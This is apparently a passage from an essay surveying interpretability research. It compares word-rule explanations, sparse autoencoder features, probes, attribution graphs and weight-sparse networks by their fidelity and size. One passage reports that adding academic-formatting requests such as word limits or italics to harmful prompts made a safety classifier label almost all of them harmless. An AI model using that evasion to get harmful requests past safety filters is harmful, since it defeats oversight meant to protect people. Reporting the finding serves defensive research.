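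*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in simplified language models. The researchers trained small models to complete sequences of nested brackets, then reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors that determine how much weight one layer gives each earlier bracket. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

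The same happened with computer code. Simplified models matched the originals more closely on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The drop in agreement was especially large for predicting words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for a language not used in training.

A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues forced the bracket model to use only the earlier bracket it had weighted most heavily. This simplified version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

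One explanation is that a network can represent an important feature weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When they kept only the two strongest dimensions of its internal representation, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four dimensions to beat chance on the hard feature. A simplification that keeps only the strongest patterns can therefore look faithful on easy examples and fail on others.

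Friedman and colleagues used small networks, simplified only one component at a time, and did not test extracted word rules. But limiting rules to 16 variables also discards information based on one set of texts, so the rules could fail in the same way. Researchers need to measure separately how closely the rules match the classifier on a second source.

Eshbaugh found that how closely a simple model imitates a network can depend on which way the data change. For a network trained on house prices in middle-income areas of California, a linear imitation accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. In the poorest tenth of areas, this fell to 29%. In the richest tenth, it stayed at about 65%, but the imitation now predicted prices better than the network did, so stable fidelity did not mean that the network was still reliable.

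### Testing rules by editing texts

Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how far each model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change. For the median pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its changes after sentences were removed accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Comparing how models respond to edits can reveal differences that comparing their labels misses.

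Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, test explanations by suppressing phrases. A phrase is necessary if suppressing it changes the classifier's label. A set of phrases is sufficient if the label stays the same when all other phrases supporting that label are suppressed and those opposing it are kept. In "A superb cast, but a waste of two hours", *waste* is sufficient for a negative label only if the label stays negative with *superb* still present.

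*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) turns similar tests into scores for a whole dataset. Comprehensiveness is how often the label changes after deleting the *k* most important parts of a text. Sufficiency is how often the label stays the same after keeping only those parts. Both scores are averages over different values of *k*, because a single value can be misleading. For example, if a review is both *dull* and *tedious*, deleting only one of the words may leave the label negative even though the classifier uses both.

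Gao and colleagues ran a deletion test on J-Miner's scorecards. For each text, they picked the active variable with the largest effect on the score and deleted the words where it had been active. They predicted beforehand whether this would move the classifier towards a positive or negative label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words at random. The table shows how often the classifier moved in the predicted direction:

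| Task | Words chosen using the scorecard | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Formal or informal | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxic comments | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 68.4% | 61.7% |

The scorecard's choices beat random deletion on every task, by an average of 12.5 points, so they identify words that affect the classifier's output more often than chance would. But the predicted direction was right only 61% of the time on average, far below the 88.8% fidelity on unedited texts. The test covered only 2,074 of the 3,300 test texts because the others had no active variable or no suitable words to delete.

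In one toxic comment, the variable *hate* was active at *dark* and *shameless*. Deleting those two words changed both the classifier's label and the scorecard's to non-toxic, while deleting *won* and *best* changed neither. The first deletion also switched off three other variables, so it doesn't show that *hate* alone caused the change. Random deletion is also a weak comparison, since many words are unimportant. Deleting the words that a word baseline ranks as most important would show whether J-Miner's variables add anything.

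Deleting words can leave an ungrammatical text unlike any in the classifier's training data, so the label may change because of the damage to the text. Replacing words avoids some of this problem. A tester could change "a dull film" to "a lively film", or add a negation, and record what the rules predict before running the classifier. Edits can also supply cases that the test texts lack. If adding a scene with *blood* to positive reviews often turns the classifier's label negative but never changes the rules' label, the rules don't capture that effect, even if they matched the classifier on every original review.

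## Checking learned features against word baselines

J-Miner names a network's internal variables after words, while a sparse autoencoder learns features from the activations and researchers name them afterwards. These features can replace words as the inputs to a tree or scorecard, and the resulting rules look just as easy to read. But a feature may predict the label no better than checking for a word, so researchers need to compare the two directly.

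### Turning activations into learned features

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a version of BERT that sorts news articles into four topics. At the layer they chose, it represents each token as 768 numbers. Their sparse autoencoder converts these numbers into the strengths of 6,144 features, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features. In a standard design, the calculation is

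```
z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec
```

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *z* is the list of feature strengths and *x̂* is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

```
loss = (sum of squared differences between x̂ and x) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)
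```

Suppose a token's activations are (2, 1). A feature that stands for (1, 0) can rebuild (2, 0) at strength 2, which leaves an error of 1. Adding a feature that stands for (0, 1) at strength 1 removes the error but raises the total strength from 2 to 3. With λ = 0.5, adding the second feature lowers the loss from 2 to 1.5. With λ = 2, it raises the loss from 5 to 6. A larger λ therefore leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A common alternative is to keep only the strongest features for each token and set the rest to 0. Kerrigan and colleagues used this method and kept 8 features per token.

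Learned features don't come with names, so researchers usually show a language model some texts in which a feature is active and ask what the texts have in common. Dugan and colleagues then checked each description by having the language model use it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on each of 50 documents. In their stricter tests, they kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.7.

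A word either occurs in a text or doesn't, but a learned feature has a separate strength at every token. To get one value per text, researchers can take the strength at the last token, the highest strength anywhere or the sum. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds up the strengths and counts a feature as present if the total is above 1. ID3 can then calculate the feature's information gain as it would for a word like *boring*.

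### A tree for financial news

Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, a worked example from an interpretability company, sorts financial news into good and bad for investors. It uses features from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model. The program picked 85 features by comparing positive and negative news, then tried every single feature, every pair and every set of three. It trained each tree on 150 texts and tested it on another 150. The best tree with one question is presumably:

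```
Is "ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts" strongly active?
  yes -> negative
  no  -> positive
```

The accuracies below follow from the scores that the program printed:

| Features in the best tree | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts | 68.6 | 57% |
| New business deal or acquisition; evaluative language | 71.7 | 70% |
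| Currency symbols and abbreviations; ending or terminating relationships; suppressed negative emotions | 72.7 | 68% |

The one-question tree correctly classified 71 of the 72 positive texts but only 14 of the 78 negative ones. Its F1 was 68.6, only slightly better than the 64.9 from labelling every text positive.

A word test for the same idea would need a list of words such as *terminate*, *dismiss* and *layoffs*. The learned feature might also detect "400 people will lose their jobs", which contains none of those words. But a reader can check a text against the list by eye, while checking the feature requires running Llama.

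The name of the feature "currency symbols and abbreviations" may also be wrong. When Goodfire looked up the most similar features, their names mentioned liquid volumes, units of measurement and numbers in games. Goodfire concluded that the feature seemed to respond to precise numbers. If so, a simple baseline would be to check whether the text contains a digit. Goodfire did not train a decision tree on words for comparison, so its example doesn't show whether the learned features helped.

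### Setting up the comparison

A fair test gives three rivals the same training and test texts:

- a tree or scorecard over words, including punctuation marks
- the same kind of model over learned features
- a probe on the raw activations from which the features came

The scorecards over learned features and over words should have the same limit on inputs, such as 5 or 16, and the same method of choosing them using the training texts. A limit makes less sense for the linear probe, because individual activations are not readable anyway. Using all the activations in a layer gives an estimate of how much a linear model could learn from it. A scorecard over the full vocabulary gives the corresponding estimate for words.

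| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| All three are about equal | Words are enough for this task, so it cannot show whether the features capture anything more. |
| Features equal words, and the probe is better | The network has extra information, but the chosen features miss it. |
| Features beat words and equal the probe | A few features hold most of what a linear model can find in the layer. |
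| Features beat words, and the probe beats both | The features add something to words but lose part of what the network has. |
| Features beat the probe | The features make learning easier, or the probe was badly built. |
| Words beat both | The layer, or the way of combining its tokens, has lost useful information about the words. |

The autoencoder calculates features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. A classifier trained on the features can still beat a probe trained on the activations if there are few labelled texts, because it is easier to learn from a handful of relevant inputs than from thousands of mixed ones.

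### Published comparisons

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. Classifiers over learned features did about as well as probes on raw activations, and which did better depended on the test set. Decision trees over features were less accurate than linear classifiers but more accurate than trees over raw activations. The researchers wrote that word-counting methods miss abstract ideas, but they did not test any.

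A word baseline appears in AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. It tests how well different methods detect 500 concepts at each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models. The concepts are the published names of sparse autoencoder features for those layers. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test texts. The ranking score is the same measure as for Aug-Tree, with 0.5 for guessing. These are the averages for six of the twelve methods:

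| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two groups | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best single learned feature, picked using the labels | 0.917 |
| Scorecard over word counts | 0.914 |
| The learned feature that the concept was named after | 0.695 |

With help from the labels, the sparse autoencoder ranked fifth, just ahead of the word baseline, although the word baseline did better at two of the four layers. The autoencoder had the advantage in readability, because a single feature matched a scorecard over every word in the training texts. It also had an advantage because the concepts came from its own features.

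When features were chosen by name, without labels, the method ranked ninth. A feature named after a concept was usually much worse at detecting it than another feature picked using labels. Wu and colleagues attributed this partly to the automatic names, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

The word score may also be too high. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma models wrote the texts without it. A word scorecard could therefore gain accuracy by telling apart the models' writing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scorecard exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text.

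Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two labels and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this approach with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from those five alone and then with the feature classifiers added.

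With plenty of training data, the feature classifiers scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't improve the average when training texts were scarce or one label was rare. The ordinary probe also did better in a direct comparison on mislabelled training data. These results concern how much information the features lose. They can't show whether the features outperform words, because there was no word baseline.

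Gallifant and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. They tested learned features from three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and jailbreaks. The features often beat both a scorecard over weighted word counts and a probe on the last token's activations. But each classifier could use every feature the autoencoder had learned, from 16,384 to 131,072 of them, so no one could read it as a whole. The lead over the probe was also small or absent on toxic comments in several languages. These are the F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B:

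| Layer | Learned features | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 31 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which limits the number of features as part of training. It adds two terms to the autoencoder's loss. One rewards a small set of features for predicting the neural classifier's own labels, and the other penalises features that are active on more than about 10% of texts. This produces at most 20 features per classifier. Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE with seven language models on news topics, film reviews and two sets of tweets.

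When the activations were rebuilt from those features alone, the classifiers kept the same label on an average of 95.9% to 98.4% of texts, depending on the language model. With 20 features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the range was 88.9% to 98.5%. Switching off one ClassifSAE feature where it was active changed the label 10% to 18% of the time, so the features affected decisions. This fidelity test also lacks a word baseline. In J-Miner's comparison, autoencoder features had the highest fidelity of the three kinds of internal variable, which suggests that ClassifSAE might have higher fidelity than a 20-word baseline, but nobody has published that test.

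Dugan and colleagues report the strongest result for learned features. On their test set of unfamiliar texts, a classifier using features from the original Gemma model had an F1 of 88.9, almost 14 points above the fine-tuned Gemma and 17 above the linguistic model. Adapting the autoencoder to the training texts raised this to 92.2, even when the classifier used only features whose descriptions had passed the 0.7 check. However, the linguistic model had no features for most ordinary words, and the researchers did not train a probe on the original Gemma's raw activations. The improvement may therefore come from Gemma's activations rather than the autoencoder.

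### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they combine tokens differently. When Kantamneni and colleagues read both features and activations at the last token, the features won on only 2.2% of datasets. When they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text but still read activations only at the last token, the features won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7% after they built an activation probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Gallifant and colleagues added up features over the whole text but gave their activation probe only the last token, so part of their features' lead may have the same cause.

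The studies also chose sparse autoencoder features differently. Gallifant and colleagues used all of them, Kantamneni and colleagues used labels to choose up to 128, and ClassifSAE used a neural classifier's labels to shape the features. In AxBench, choosing one feature with labels instead of by name raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. A result for sparse autoencoders can therefore depend more on how a study chooses features than on the autoencoder.

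Some datasets are too easy to show a difference between methods. In the peer reviews studied by Dugan and colleagues, the linguistic model was already almost perfect. Among the features that best identified machine-written reviews, one was active on the word *thorough* and another on *potential*. The word *thorough* occurred in 79,708 machine-written reviews and 9,606 human ones. A tree could test for these words directly.

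Translation is a harder test because a list of English words is useless on Korean text. On prompts in other languages and encodings, Bricken and colleagues got a ranking score of 0.96 with learned features and 0.90 with raw activations. Gallifant and colleagues found that features still worked when training was in English and testing was in other languages, although F1 was 15% to 20% lower than when both were in the same language.

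But some learned features depend on English just as a word test does. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French texts, and it did not activate on the French translation of the phrase.

### Looking for unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests measure the wrong thing. In AxBench and the 113 tasks, the researchers already know which concept they want to detect, and with labelled examples a probe is an obvious choice. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. For example, a researcher studying why people click on headlines may not consider surprise, though it is a familiar concept, until a feature for it turns out to predict clicks.

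One example is a feature for protest that is active on both the headlines "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?", which share no informative words. A ranking of words by information gain might list *protest* and *streets* far apart, leaving the reader to notice the connection.

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their feature classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics, as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When they added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the probe labelled almost all of them harmless. Phrases found by inspecting the probe's raw activations worked far less well.

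Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe could find the same kind of labeling mistakes, but the researchers tried one only after noticing the problem through the feature.

Learned features still need to be checked against a word baseline, because a list of words ranked by information gain also requires no concept chosen in advance. For the harmful prompts, "2000 words" or *italics* might have appeared near the top of such a list. A suitable test would give people equally long lists of words and learned features, ask them to write down what they think predicts the label, and count how many of their ideas correctly predict the label on new texts.

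### Errors that favour learned features

A word baseline can perform worse than a learned feature because its builder removed the useful evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a ranking score of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. A baseline that discards punctuation and spaces would miss this difference, and the feature would then seem to capture something deeper about the writing.

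The network's prompt can also give learned features an advantage. Goodfire's program asked Llama whether each news item was good or bad for investors before reading the features. Llama could have already begun computing an overall answer, so a feature might reflect that answer rather than the concept in its name. A word test doesn't use Llama's answer. Reading the features without asking the question would show how much of their accuracy depends on it.

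Searching many combinations on the test texts is a more serious mistake. Goodfire tried 98,770 sets of three features and reported the one with the highest F1 on the 150 test texts. If 98,770 people independently labelled those texts by tossing coins, the best would be expected to get about 68% right, which is the winning tree's accuracy. Because the sets overlap, luck could have raised the top score by less than this example suggests, but a fair score would still require new texts. Goodfire also chose the initial 85 features using the labels of 200 of the 300 texts it later divided between training and testing.

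A feature's description can be broader than what the feature detects. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the language model may describe the feature as detecting the name "Tom", and the description will pass the check. They compared some of their descriptions with exact text patterns and found that about half were almost perfect, while the others were too broad to varying degrees.

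Weak activations cause the opposite problem. In SAEfarer, a tool Kerrigan and colleagues built for exploring features, one feature is strongly active on nuclear weapons and weakly active on international conflict in general. Another is strongly active on the Space Shuttle and weakly active on a person being "shuttled" from place to place. If a tree tests only whether such a feature is active, texts that do not fit the feature's name will often pass the test. Raising the activation threshold makes the name more accurate, but the tree may then classify fewer texts correctly.

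Even an autoencoder that has learned very little can produce features with convincing names and good scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for predicting a label from a few features, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Anyone who reports that five learned features beat five words should therefore also report how well five features from a partly random autoencoder do on the same texts.

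## Whether size limits the reading of neural networks too

A single learned feature can sometimes replace a long list of words, but a full description of a neural network might need millions of features. Such a description would be as unreadable as a decision tree with millions of leaves. How small an explanation can be depends on how closely it has to match the network and which terms it may use.

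### Stating the question precisely

Choose a minimum fidelity *f*, such as 95%, and a set of terms *T*, such as single words or learned features. The question is how large this quantity is:

```
Size(f, T) = size of the smallest explanation that uses only terms in T
             and has a fidelity of at least f
```

For a model that replaces the network instead of explaining it, accuracy takes the place of fidelity.

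The choice of terms can make an enormous difference. The smallest exact tree for the 21-word majority vote has 705,432 leaves if each question tests one word, but only two if a question can ask whether at least 11 of the 21 words occur. However, a tree can also look short because a language model answers its only question, like the earlier one for complaints. A fair measure has to include what the reader must know to answer the questions:

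```
Total size = size of the explanation + size of the definitions of its terms
```

For the majority vote, the definitions are a list of 21 words. For the question about complaints, they are the whole language model.

No set of terms gives every classifier a short description. With 20 word features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of words, and a classifier can label each one either way, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible classifiers. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than *k* bits, so some classifiers need at least 1,048,576 bits, or about 130,000 characters of text. Fewer than one in 1,000 can be described in at least 11 fewer bits.

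Trained networks learn from data with a lot of structure, so they are not random picks from this huge collection. Good terms might therefore make them much easier to describe, but researchers can only find out by trying.

### Barnett's case for penalising large trees

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett proposed a looser version of simulatability. Under the usual version, no program that outperforms people could count as interpretable, because a person could match it by working through its steps. Under Barnett's alternative, theory simulatability, an algorithm passes if a person can study it for a few hours and then run it with only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. A program that searches through possible moves in a game could pass, but a neural network would fail because nobody could memorise its weights or explain how it makes decisions without them.

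Barnett's main example was tree regularisation, a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that trains a network to be easy to imitate with a small decision tree. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

```
loss = prediction error + λ × average path length of a tree that imitates the network
```

A larger λ pushes the network harder to behave like a small tree. Training requires calculating how a tiny change in each weight affects the penalty. A tree cannot provide this, so a second network estimates the path length, which nearly doubles the training time. The resulting networks did much better than ordinary decision trees on the same tasks, but the trees describing them were only approximate.

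A commenter objected that a large tree fails Barnett's test, since nobody could remember all its questions. Barnett agreed that only small trees are interpretable and pointed out that the method penalises large ones. The commenter replied that a complex task such as image classification would still need a large tree for decent accuracy, and asked why anyone would keep the network if a small tree were good enough. Barnett answered that the goal was to combine a network's performance with an understandable interpretation, and conceded that tree regularisation did not achieve this.

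The commenter was right about trees that test single pixels or words, since even a 21-word vote can require a huge tree. But a task that needs a large tree over pixels might need only a small one over concepts such as *wheel* and *window*, if someone could define those concepts reliably. The penalty also produces a different network rather than explaining an existing one, and the new network may be simpler because it has learned less.

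### Dividing a network into readable parts

*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, by a machine learning engineer, proposes arranging neural networks in a tree. Each part would be small enough for a person to check, and limits on what the parts can pass to each other would keep the information they exchange simple.

The proposal estimated that people could understand about 50,000 parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) well enough to rebuild that part of a network, and expressed hope of reaching 500,000 within a few years. A hypothetical future model with 300 trillion parameters would have 600 million parts of that larger size. Simplification would have to shrink the model about a thousandfold to reduce this to 500,000 parts of the same size.

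Even if that worked, one person checking one part a day would need 500,000 working days, or about 2,000 years, and would also have to check the connections between the parts. Shapiro's chess trees had the same drawback on a much smaller scale. Dividing the problem made each tree readable but slightly increased the total number of nodes. The engineer acknowledged that more pieces mean more work for the reader, and suggested looking for a balance between the size of the parts and their number.

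### How larger dictionaries split features

Sparse autoencoders avoid having to divide the network by hand. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
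|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

The single San Francisco feature split into more specific ones as the dictionary grew. A simplified example shows why training can favour this. Suppose texts about San Francisco's bridges have activations of (10, 1), and texts about its former prison have activations of (10, −1). With the autoencoder's penalty on total strength set at λ = 2, the losses are:

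| Features available | Error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for the city | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| One for the city, plus a correction for each topic | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| A separate feature for each topic | 0 | 10.05 | 20.1 |

If there is room for only one feature, it represents San Francisco. With more room, the loss is lowest with one feature for the bridges, another for the prison and none for the city as a whole. A rule about the city then needs several features joined by "or", much as a rule about boredom needs *dull*, *tedious* and *tiresome*.

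In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a related kind of dictionary. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word *during*, and no feature was active on all twelve. Features also tended to be less general in larger dictionaries.

A larger dictionary also covers new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries but not in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. However, a dictionary can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state"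 could together identify New York City.

The dictionary can grow without making the explanation of each text longer, just as a huge decision tree can have short paths. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. But 300 features are far more than J-Miner's budget of 16 variables, and they describe only one token at one layer. At that rate, a 200-token review could have up to 60,000 activations to interpret.

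### Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features combine to produce one output. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the parts of the network that process each token separately. The replacement uses learned features and tries to produce the same results as the original parts.
2. Run a prompt and make a node for each token, active feature and likely output. Add error nodes for the differences between the replacement and the original.
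3. Connect the nodes. A connection's strength is the activation of the feature it comes from, multiplied by a weight.
4. Calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths, then remove the nodes and connections with little influence.
5. Group similar features by hand to make a simpler diagram.

In step 4, the program ignores plus and minus signs and rescales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its connections. If the output gets 60% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets half its input from the token *Dallas*, the path from *Dallas* through that feature has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The program then adds up the influences of all such paths.

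An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four different sizes and measured its completeness. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph, not from error nodes or nodes that pruning removed:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

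The default setting kept 55 nodes. Raising completeness from 0.58 to 0.70 took 28 extra nodes, but going from 0.70 to 0.83 took another 82. This resembles a chain of rare words, where each further improvement requires more questions. Pruning generally cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduced completeness by about 20%.

Even before pruning, the graph leaves out other information. It takes as given which earlier tokens the network draws on, so it doesn't explain how the part of the network called attention selects them. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts *Sally*. The graph shows that the earlier *Sally* contributed, but not that attention selected it because it had followed *Aunt*. The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an output.

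Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for *Dallas* activating features for *Texas*, which helped produce *Austin*. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered *Sacramento*.

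That experiment is good evidence for the Texas step, but Lindsey and colleagues estimated that even their successful explanations captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure the completeness of the final hand-drawn diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

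Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other part fixed at its average activation. That loss is roughly the same as giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

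Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improved this trade-off. With more total weights but the same number of nonzero weights, the model predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

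There is a trade-off between capability and readability, but it is not fixed. Larger models need longer descriptions, because a full description must give the position of each nonzero weight. With ten times as many possible positions, each nonzero weight needs about 3.3 more bits. Anyone describing the whole model has to include all of this extra information, though someone who wants to understand one task can ignore most of it.

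Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The circuit for closing quotation marks had only nine connections. One part detected an opening quotation mark, another identified its type, and a later part copied this information to the end of the text. The main components of a circuit for counting nested brackets had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation had another 1,217.

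The bracket explanation could be used to predict a mistake correctly. The circuit estimates bracket nesting depth by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so a long list should weaken the signal. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A reader of a word tree can make the same kind of prediction, for example that the tree will label "not bad" as negative.

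Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They also remain difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had understandable roles on their own, far more than in an ordinary model. Reading millions of weights would still take a long time, even if each one were understandable. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to produce extremely large circuits, and say some of it may have no simple description.

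### How many rules describe one feature

Learned features can also be hard to describe individually. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to replace example texts and informal names with explicit rules. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and in particular its attention heads, the parts that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found three kinds of rule:

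- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as *if* followed later by *then*.
- **Absence rules** suppress a feature when something else occurs. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but less so if *twitter* appeared earlier.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when *games* appears several times.

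The program ranked up to 10,000 possible skip-gram rules for each feature and predicted that the feature would be active if any chosen rule matched. About 100 rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and their descriptions were less accurate.

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. Describing these 14,400 features with 100 rules each would take 1.44 million rules and still leave out the rest of the network. The test was also relatively easy, because it compared the texts on which each feature was most active with texts on which it was inactive, and left out the weaker activations in between.

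Skip-gram rules alone can also be misleading. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had absence rules. Each copy of a suppressing token added to a text, up to four, lowered the feature's activation further. This interaction is like the one between *not* and *bad*. Someone looking only at texts that activate a feature could easily miss the suppression, because the suppressing token is usually absent from them.

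### When better terms make explanations shorter

These results show that explanations often grow, but they don't show that explanations must grow equally fast whatever terms they use. In the J-Miner tests, one variable matched the classifiers more often on average than 16 words did, although sarcastic headlines were hard to describe even with 64 variables.

Ameisen and colleagues found another improvement that didn't require more features. An earlier design had a separate set of features for each layer. In their new design, the cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute directly to many later layers, so a graph doesn't need a copy of it at each layer. With 10 million features in both designs, the average path from prompt to output on one example fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

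Shorter paths also leave fewer places for errors. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they fully explain 0.8² = 64% of a two-step path but only 0.8⁴ = 41% of a four-step path. On another prompt, completeness was similar for the old and new designs (0.78 and 0.80), but the share of influence that led back to the prompt without passing through an error node rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

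A network's own neurons might also be good terms. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole appears to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. If the estimate holds up, researchers may not need a separate dictionary of millions of features, which would make the definitions much shorter. But they would still have to explain how the neurons work together. The audits behind the estimate are preliminary, and according to the commentary, the two figures in the apparent improvement from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

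Better names can help too. The Jacobian lens, which J-Miner uses to name internal variables, averages measurements from many positions in texts, including some very noisy ones. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups with poor results. This version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, without making the output longer.

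### Translating activations into text

The most flexible terms are ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to write a description of a list of activations and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstructions.

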